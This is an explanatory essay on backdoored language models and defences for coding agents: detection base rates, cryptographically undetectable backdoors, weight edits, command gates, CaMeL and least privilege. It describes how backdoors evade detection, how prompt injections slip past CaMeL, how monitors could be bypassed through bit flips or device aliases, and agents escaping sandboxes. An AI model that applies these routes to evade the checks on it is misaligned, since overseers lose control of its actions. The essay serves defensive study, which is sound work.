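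### What a second test adds

Suppose the company runs a second test with the same error rates on every flagged model, and the two tests make their mistakes independently. Both tests flag about 84 of the 100 tampered models. They also flag about 936 of the 99,900 clean models, since 9.7% of 9.7% is less than 1%. One in 12 of the models flagged twice has therefore been tampered with, and a third such test would raise that share to almost half. But each additional test also increases the number of tampered models missed, which is about 16 of the 100 with two tests.

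The calculation fails if the tests make the same mistakes. Two detectors that both look for unusually large weights would probably flag the same harmless but odd model, so the second would add almost no evidence. A better second test uses a different kind of evidence. For example, after a detector flags a model's weights, the company could run Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner and try any candidate trigger it returns. A trigger that makes the model run a malicious command would confirm the tampering, whatever the base rate.

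Failing to find a trigger would be much weaker evidence, because tests that rely on different evidence detect different attacks. Tanveer tried a small leakage test, modelled on Bullwinkel and colleagues' first steps, on two of the altered Llama models. The malicious phrase appeared in 31 of 39 outputs from the model fine-tuned on poisoned data, but the trigger never did. Neither appeared in the directly edited model's outputs. If the company rejected only models that failed both a leakage test and a weight test, it could let in a Lazarus edit that the weight test had caught. Rejecting models that failed either test would catch more kinds of attack but also exclude more clean models, about 18% of them if each test wrongly flags 9.7%.

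### Backdoors that querying cannot reveal

Better detectors would improve these rates, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors evade every efficient detector. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

In one example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With this key, it can slightly alter any application, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. The firm could sell this service to applicants.

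The first construction uses digital signatures. It works if four premises hold:

1. One-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography assumes that they exist. Cryptographers have shown how to build digital signatures from any one-way function.
2. The attacker can add a program for checking signatures to the model before delivering it.
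3. Some part of the input can hold a signature without attracting attention.
4. The examiner can only submit inputs and read the answers.

The altered model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature of that message. It gives the attacker's answer if the signature is valid and its normal answer otherwise. The model contains only the public key, and the attacker keeps the private one.

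To find an input on which the altered and original models differ, an examiner would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible under premise 1. If one input in 2¹²⁸ carried a valid signature, an examiner guessing at random would need about 10²² years on average to find one, even at a billion inputs per second. Even examples of working triggers don't help an outsider produce new ones.

Premise 4 matters because the construction defeats testing but not necessarily inspection. An examiner who can read the weights might notice the added signature check, even though they still couldn't trigger it.

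### A backdoor hidden from inspection

For a narrower class of models, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a backdoor that stays undetectable even if the examiner sees all the weights and the training data. The models have a single hidden layer with random incoming weights, which training never changes. For an input x, the model computes

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The vectors gᵢ and the numbers bᵢ are random, and training sets only the outgoing weights wᵢ. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure exactly, on the prescribed data, but secretly chooses the random numbers so that adding a certain secret vector to any input shifts every cosine by about half a turn. A half-turn shift reverses a cosine's sign, so a weighted sum of 1.1 becomes about −1.1, and the model's answer flips.

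The proof assumes that nobody can efficiently tell the attacker's numbers from truly random ones. Doing so would be at least as hard as certain problems of finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers rely on for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. A second version, for networks whose neurons output zero for negative sums, assumes instead that it is hard to find certain faint patterns in random data.

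Checking the training run doesn't help in either case unless the check also covers where the random numbers came from. But this backdoor is easier to copy than the one based on signatures, because someone who sees an application before and after the alteration can subtract one from the other to get the secret vector, then use it on any other application.

### Stealth edits and validation sets

Tyukin and colleagues reached a related conclusion without cryptography. They showed that someone who edits a single neuron can, with high probability, leave a model's results on a fixed validation set unchanged without knowing what the set contains. A validation set is a group of examples that developers hold back from training to test the model. *Stealth edits to large language models* (2024) extends this work to language models.

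Geometry explains why validation examples are unlikely to reveal the edit. Suppose the edited neuron receives vectors of length 1 with 200 components, and fires only if a vector's overlap with the trigger's vector exceeds 0.5. If the vectors of ordinary inputs point in random directions, each one's chance of making the neuron fire is at most e^(−200 × 0.5² / 2), or about one in 72 billion. Even with a million validation examples, the chance that any of them reveals the edit is at most about one in 72,000.

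Real activations don't point in random directions. If they varied along only 20 independent directions, the same formula would give a limit of 8% per example, which would not protect the attacker. The result also applies only to tests of the model's answers. An edit can leave every validation answer unchanged and still stand out in the weights, as the Lazarus edits often do.

### How far the results apply to language models

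Of these results, the one about signatures carries over most directly. A bug report can easily contain a signature that looks like a string of random characters, and networks can compute the signature check. According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic operations directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. No amount of testing can therefore rule out a backdoor planted by an attacker who controls the weights, but inspecting the model remains an option.

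The stronger result does not cover trained language models. Developers start training with random weights but then adjust nearly all of them by gradient descent, which could disrupt a pattern hidden in the initial weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. So there is no proof either that someone can hide a backdoor in a language model from every efficient inspection or that inspection will always work.

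Kaneko gives a reason for optimism about backdoors planted by poisoned data. If the attacker influences training only through labels marking the inputs that should trigger the malicious response, the model has to learn the trigger rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too, so the attacker can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

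Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attackers' models told triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret multipliers, and both sides' models did no better than chance.

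The argument shows that a defender with labelled examples of triggers can work out the trigger rule. It doesn't show that they can detect a backdoor in the first place, and they usually have no examples until an attack has happened or a scanner has found some. The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights or controls the randomness of training, so it provides no assurance against a dishonest developer.

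### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. Further training can fail to remove it, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and that gradient descent leaves unchanged. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether removing dormant neurons would work against Lazarus. In Tanveer's tests, switching off the least active 1% of selected neurons stopped the backdoor in one Llama model but not the one in Phi-2.

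Another approach leaves the model alone and changes how the company uses it. In the loan example, the bank could make several copies of an application, add small random amounts to the numbers in each, and average the model's answers. If the secret alteration is much smaller than this noise, the original and altered applications get nearly the same result. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this works for any model, even one built maliciously, if the correct answers change only gradually with the input. But an attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger alteration, and too much noise makes the answers useless. It is also unclear what a small random change would be for a coding agent, since changing one character can break a program.

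*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents methods that provably reduce or remove the effect of some undetectable backdoors, using only queries to the model. The methods use an idea from theoretical computer science, working out the answer to one question from the answers to random other questions. Suppose the correct answer for a number x is 3x, and a backdoored model gets this right except that it answers 100 for x = 7. To get the answer for 7, the user picks a random number, say 4, asks the model about 11 and 4, and subtracts the answers. This gives 33 − 12 = 21, which is correct, and the user doesn't need to know that 7 is the trigger. The attacker cannot prepare for the questions because the user chooses them at random.

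Such methods depend on the structure of the correct answers, not on the model. Where that structure is known, this is an advantage, because an attacker can't change it by tampering with the weights. But nobody knows how to work out the right fix for one bug from the fixes for randomly chosen others, so the software company can't yet protect its coding agent this way.

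## Limits enforced outside the model

If the software company cannot be sure of finding or removing every backdoor, it can assume that its coding agent's model is already compromised and rely on a smaller component to limit what the agent does. The classic choice is a reference monitor, whose guarantee doesn't depend on the model's weights.

### The command gate

The idea goes back to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson's panel assumed that one of these users would attack the computer by running hostile programs. A coding agent with a backdoor is in much the same position, since it has legitimate access to the system it works in.

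A reference monitor must check every relevant action, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to verify. For the company, the monitor is a gate that compares each of the agent's commands with a list of permitted commands.

The first requirement is the hardest to meet with a coding agent. Suppose the gate permits the command that runs the company's tests. That command executes whatever code is in the test files, which the agent may have just edited. The gate would approve the harmless-looking command without checking what that code does. The operating system therefore also has to restrict the approved program and everything it starts, for example by running the tests in a sandbox without passwords or internet access.

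Remembered approvals cause a similar problem. If the gate approved a build script yesterday and the agent has changed it since, the approval was for a different script. In a 1975 paper on secure design, Saltzer and Schroeder warned against relying on remembered checks. Levchenko (2017) reproduces the warning in *CSE 127*, a set of lecture slides. The company can avoid the problem by tying each approval to the script's hash.

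The company can protect the gate from tampering by running it on another machine, or at least under an account the agent cannot use. The list of permitted commands needs the same protection. If the list is in the code repository the agent edits, the agent can add a command and wait for someone to install the new version.

The third requirement matters because normal use seldom reveals a security flaw. Saltzer and Schroeder note that ordinary users don't try improper ways to gain access, so reviewers have to read the code line by line. A gate that accepts whole lines of text for a command shell is hard to review because one line can contain several commands. A simpler gate accepts only a program's name and a separate list of arguments. With six permitted programs and ten permitted argument patterns for each, reviewers have 60 cases to check.

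The gate should also refuse any command that is not on its list of permitted commands. If someone leaves out a legitimate command, the agent gets stuck and the company soon notices. With a list of forbidden commands, an omission lets a harmful command through, and nobody may notice for years.

Hiring people to attack the gate is useful but cannot replace this review. Anderson's panel noted that every known team hired to break into a computer system had succeeded. The panel added that a team's failure would show only that the system's security was unknown.

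### Governable AI

*Governable AI*, the framework by Wang and colleagues, applies the same strategy to an AI system that aims to cause a catastrophe and has full knowledge of the weaknesses in the software around it. The AI system runs on one device, and a rule enforcement module runs on another, between the AI and the machinery it controls. The module passes on acceptable commands and corrects or blocks the rest. For example, if the AI in a self-driving car requests a steering angle of 40 degrees at a speed where the rules allow only 10, the module sends 10 to the steering.

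Specialists such as traffic authorities write the rules in a restricted language, without recursion or probabilities. The module's inputs have a limited range, so engineers can test or prove its behaviour for every input. To change the rules, an authorised person signs the new version on an offline machine, using a key that never leaves a USB device. The system can also require several signatures, such as those of any three of five officials. A thief would then need three keys, and the officials could still update the rules if two keys were lost.

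A security chip starts a chain of signature checks on the operating system and the module, and the module checks the signature on the rules. The operating system then lets only the module use the ports that control the machinery.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini plan routes on small grid maps. On its own, the model succeeded in 90% of trials on 3×3 maps and 10% on 7×7 maps. When a module outside the model rejected illegal moves and let the model try again, the model succeeded every time. This shows that the module can catch mistakes, but the model wasn't trying to defeat it. In separate tests, the system refused to load altered versions of the module and the rules, and stopped another program from opening a protected port.

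The port test was too narrow to support the conclusion that no other program can get access, even one with administrator rights. The published code identifies the port by its file name, so a program with administrator rights could probably get past the check by creating a second name for the same device. This flaw in the prototype can be fixed, but a reference monitor must not leave such a route open.

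### What the proof covers

The proof describes the module as a function, rectify(c, r, s), which takes the AI's command c, the rules r and the current state s of the machinery, and returns the command to carry out. Its central premise is that there is a set of rules q such that

rectify(c, q, s) is acceptable for every command c and every state s

The proof also assumes that the module computes this function correctly, that nobody can forge a signature, and that different files never have the same hash. It follows that the loaded module is the signed one, that the loaded rules are q, and that every command reaching the machinery is acceptable.

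This argument mainly establishes the authenticity condition. Soundness depends almost entirely on the premise about q, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge by saying that the completeness of the rules is outside the scope of their work. The premise is plausible for a limit on steering angles, but nobody has written rules that turn every harmful program a coding agent might produce into an acceptable one.

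The analysis of attacks has a more serious gap. Wang and colleagues list nine attack paths, including bypassing the module, altering the rules and stealing a key. They argue that the AI can't bypass the module without compromising the operating system, and that the security chip and signature checks prevent that compromise. But a signature on Linux only shows that nobody has altered it. Its tens of millions of lines of code can still contain flaws, and an AI that knew every flaw could exploit the unaltered operating system while it was running. A smaller operating system would fit the threat model better.

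Wang and colleagues recommend existing rule engines, including Drools, a general-purpose program that needs a Java runtime. Years of industrial use are a reason to trust Drools, but verifying all of it would take far more work than verifying a gate with 60 cases.

### Hardware faults that software can trigger

The framework also assumes that no hardware attacks occur. This clearly excludes a person who opens the controller and rewires it, but it is less clear whether it excludes Rowhammer, which uses only a program to disturb the hardware. Wang and colleagues say that software attacks on hardware components remain in scope, yet none of their nine paths covers a fault that a program causes after the signature checks have finished, or software that makes a processor miscalculate by changing its voltage or clock speed.

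Suppose the command gate stores a 1 for each permitted command and a 0 for each forbidden one. A single bit flip could permit a forbidden command, even though the signature on the rules was valid when the gate loaded them. The gate could instead store "permitted" as an eight-bit pattern and "forbidden" as the same pattern with every bit reversed, and treat any other value as forbidden. An attacker would have to flip all eight bits to permit a forbidden command. Flips in the gate's own instructions could still make it skip the check, so the gate also needs error-correcting memory and repeated checks of its code.

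Running the gate on separate hardware helps more, because an agent that takes over its own server through bit flips can still only send requests to the gate. To flip bits in the gate's memory, it would have to make the gate's software access particular memory rows extremely often. That is much harder, and limiting requests per second makes it harder still.

### CaMeL

A gate that sees only the final command can't tell who influenced it. An instruction to email a file may come from the user or from a stranger's bug report. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps track of the difference. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a bug report and email the summary to a colleague. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design, it would handle the request in four steps:

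1. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the bug report, and writes a short program that fetches the report, summarises it and sends the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. To summarise the report, the interpreter calls a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the tags against the company's policies and allows or refuses the call.

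If the bug report contains an instruction to send passwords to a stranger, the planning model never reads that instruction, so it doesn't add that step to the program. The instruction can still distort the summary. If the user had asked the agent to reply to an address given in the report, the attacker could also choose the recipient, and only a policy could stop the email.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured CaMeL's protection without any policies, using office, banking, messaging and travel tasks in which a main agent delegated work to several specialised agents. Across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases on average without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The researchers did not adapt the attacks to the defence, so the results don't show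 how either model would fare against a more determined attacker.

All the remaining attacks succeeded because one agent copied untrusted text into its request to another. The second agent's planning model treated the request as if it came from its user and followed the instruction hidden in it. Peters-Gill and colleagues then made the interpreter pass such text separately, where the planning model could not read it. After this change, none of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded.

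The protection makes agents less useful. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), however, reports comparable task performance with CaMeL on an earlier benchmark. Most of the failures occurred because the planning model had to write its program before seeing any data, so the agent couldn't add steps in response to a result. The drop in success rate could be large for coding agents, because fixing a bug usually means reading an error message and then deciding what to try next.

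Planning is harder still for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write programs with about 40 branches to cover what might appear on the screen. Their agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the best unprotected ones. Attackers could also steer an agent between branches already in the program. For example, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could make the agent click it, because the program included a step for closing cookie notices.

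The tags can also be wrong. Suppose a program sets a value to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if the bug report mentions passwords. If the value stays "no", the interpreter may still mark it as trusted, although it depends on the report. CaMeL has a stricter mode intended to prevent this. Refusals can also reveal information. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an attacker who saw the full details of refused requests could learn about private notes. Revealing only which tool the system had refused was harmless.

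### A backdoor in the planning model

Foerster and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot access or modify the planning model. This assumption may be false if the company uses an open-weight model that someone has edited with Lazarus.

CaMeL would still block some triggers, because a phrase in a bug report or a server's error message would never reach the planning model. But the model does read the user's request, which might contain a trigger such as the name of the company's repository. The model could then write the attacker's command into the program, and the interpreter would run it as if the user had asked for it.

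The policies still apply, because the interpreter enforces them, but some offer little protection. The design treats the program as trusted, so a policy that allows emails to any address obtained from a trusted source would also allow an email to an address that the compromised model had written into the program. A fixed list of recipients that the model can't change would block that email. The experiments by Peters-Gill and Foerster and their colleagues used no policies, so they provide no evidence of protection in this case.

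| Compromised part | What the attacker can do | What still limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Text from outside | Change values and influence which planned branch runs | The program and the policies |
| Quarantined model | The same, more reliably | The program and the policies |
| Planning model | Write any program that uses the available tools | Policies that don't trust the program |
| Interpreter or policies | Use any available tool in any way | Limits enforced elsewhere, such as by the operating system |

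### Harms that no rule mentions

Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the permissions its job requires. To set up a gate this way, the company lists what the agent needs to fix bugs. That list is much shorter and more familiar than a list of every harmful action, which nobody could complete in advance.

Microsoft's advice on Lazarus follows this principle. According to Help Net Security, the company recommends minimal permissions, isolated sandboxes for agent-generated code, and limits on outgoing network traffic. If the agent can connect only to an internal server with reviewed software packages, a command to download the attacker's script fails, even if nobody predicted that command.

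Delegation can weaken these limits if each agent is checked separately. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes giving an agent only those permissions that everyone in the chain above it also holds. For example, a developer may read, edit, test and release code, a planning agent may read, edit and test it, and a third agent may read, test and release it. When the third agent works for the other two, it can only read and test the code.

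Actions that are harmless separately can also do harm together. An agent may need to read a customer file and to post on a public forum, but posting after reading could leak the file. Tallam's design records what an agent has done in a session and can forbid outside messages after the agent has read confidential data. In a test of the core software, these decisions took millionths of a second. Tallam argues for the design's security properties but does not formally prove them, and has not yet tested the whole system with working agents.

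### Harm through permitted actions

Least privilege doesn't stop an agent from doing harm within its assigned task, such as weakening the login code while fixing a bug. A gate can check that the agent edited only certain files, but not that the new code is secure.

The company can separate permission to write code from permission to release it. Saltzer and Schroeder compare such arrangements to a bank's safe-deposit box that needs two keys. The agent proposes a change, and the gate releases it only after a human reviewer has signed that exact version. The reviewer should see the change as the gate received it, because a compromised agent could describe a harmful change as harmless.

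Human approval works only for actions that are fairly rare. If the agent runs 400 commands a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, reviewing them takes more than three hours a day, and the reviewer will probably stop reading them properly. Reviewing two releases a day for half an hour each takes only one hour. The company should therefore let routine commands run in the sandbox without approval and keep human approval for releases, changes to permissions and the deletion of important data.

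A second model from another supplier can review every change, including those that people have no time to review. Its weights are unlikely to have been edited in the same way. But both suppliers may have trained their models on the same poisoned web pages, and the code under review may contain instructions aimed at the reviewing model. Human and model reviewers can also miss a well-hidden flaw. Mandatory review can therefore guarantee that no unreviewed code is released, but not that all released code is secure.

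### Compromise of the gate itself

The monitor also has a supply chain, signing keys and hardware, so an attacker may target these instead of the model. An attacker with the rule-signing key can sign a rule that permits everything, and one who corrupts the compiler can put a hidden exception in the monitor, as Thompson did in the Unix login program.

This objection is correct, but the gate is much easier to protect than the model. Reviewers can read a few hundred lines of code but not 80 billion weights. The company can rebuild the gate with unrelated compilers and use attestation to check which version is running. The gate also needs to change far less often than a coding model, so each update can get a proper review. Wang and colleagues' module checks version numbers as well as signatures before an update, which should keep an attacker from reinstalling validly signed old rules.

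For the most serious actions, the company could require approval from two gates that different suppliers built for different hardware. If each gate had a 1% chance of an exploitable flaw and the flaws were independent, the chance that both had one would be one in 10,000. The true figure would be higher, because the suppliers might use the same library or misunderstand the same rule. The second gate would also block more legitimate requests. If each gate wrongly refused 2% of them, again independently, the pair would refuse about 4%.

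Separate machines help only if no unintended connection joins them. In 2026, AI agents got out of test environments that their developers believed were isolated, so a company needs evidence that its sandbox is isolated. It can list every network connection, shared disk and account that links the agent to the outside, then try each from inside the sandbox while a separate device records the traffic. This tests only the listed routes, so someone also has to check how the list was made.

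### Claims about actions and claims about the model

As long as the gate and the components it relies on remain intact, the company can make well-supported claims about actions, for example that no command runs without the gate's approval or that no code is released without a reviewer's signature.

The same limits can't establish that the model has no backdoor or hidden objective, and a record of good behaviour is weak evidence that it has none. If a trigger appears in one task in 10,000 on average, there is about a 90% chance that it won't appear in the first 1,000 tasks, in which case the gate's log would look the same as a clean model's. A refused command can be more informative. If the agent is correcting a spelling mistake and asks to download a program from an unknown website, the company has a good reason to stop it and examine the weights and memory, even though the gate has already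 prevented the download.
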